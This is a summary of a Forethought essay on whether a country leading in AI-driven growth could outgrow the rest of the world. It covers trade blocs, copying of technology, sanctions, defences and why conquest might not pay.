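Forethought argues that countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a leader with a quarter of world output would fall behind the other three-quarters if they traded freely among themselves. It would need more than half to stay ahead. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would put the United States at about 70 percent. No country is self-sufficient, and a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. A leader whose economy was doubling every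 year could accept that loss.

Forethought's essay tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. Followers can take apart a robot or train on a rival's AI outputs without repeating the research. American firms would also want to sell their AI to German factories, which would then build the new machines in Germany. The essay deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader from outgrowing them.

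If a country reached 90 or 99 percent of world output, sanctions would hardly hurt it and non-recognition would be a nuisance at most. It could afford missile defences and border surveillance on a scale nobody has tried, although it would need to be very sure the defences worked before it provoked a nuclear state. Foreign pressure limits conquest today because powers need each other, and a large enough economic lead could weaken that limit.

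However, conquest would make it harder for a leader to get past half of world output. According to Forethought, the easiest way to do so is through a bloc of the United States and its allies, which together already produce more than half. A leader that started annexing its neighbours would frighten those allies and give them good reason to trade with others. It would do better to wait until it no longer needed them. By then, machines at home would produce almost everything, so it would gain little from a foreign province except land.
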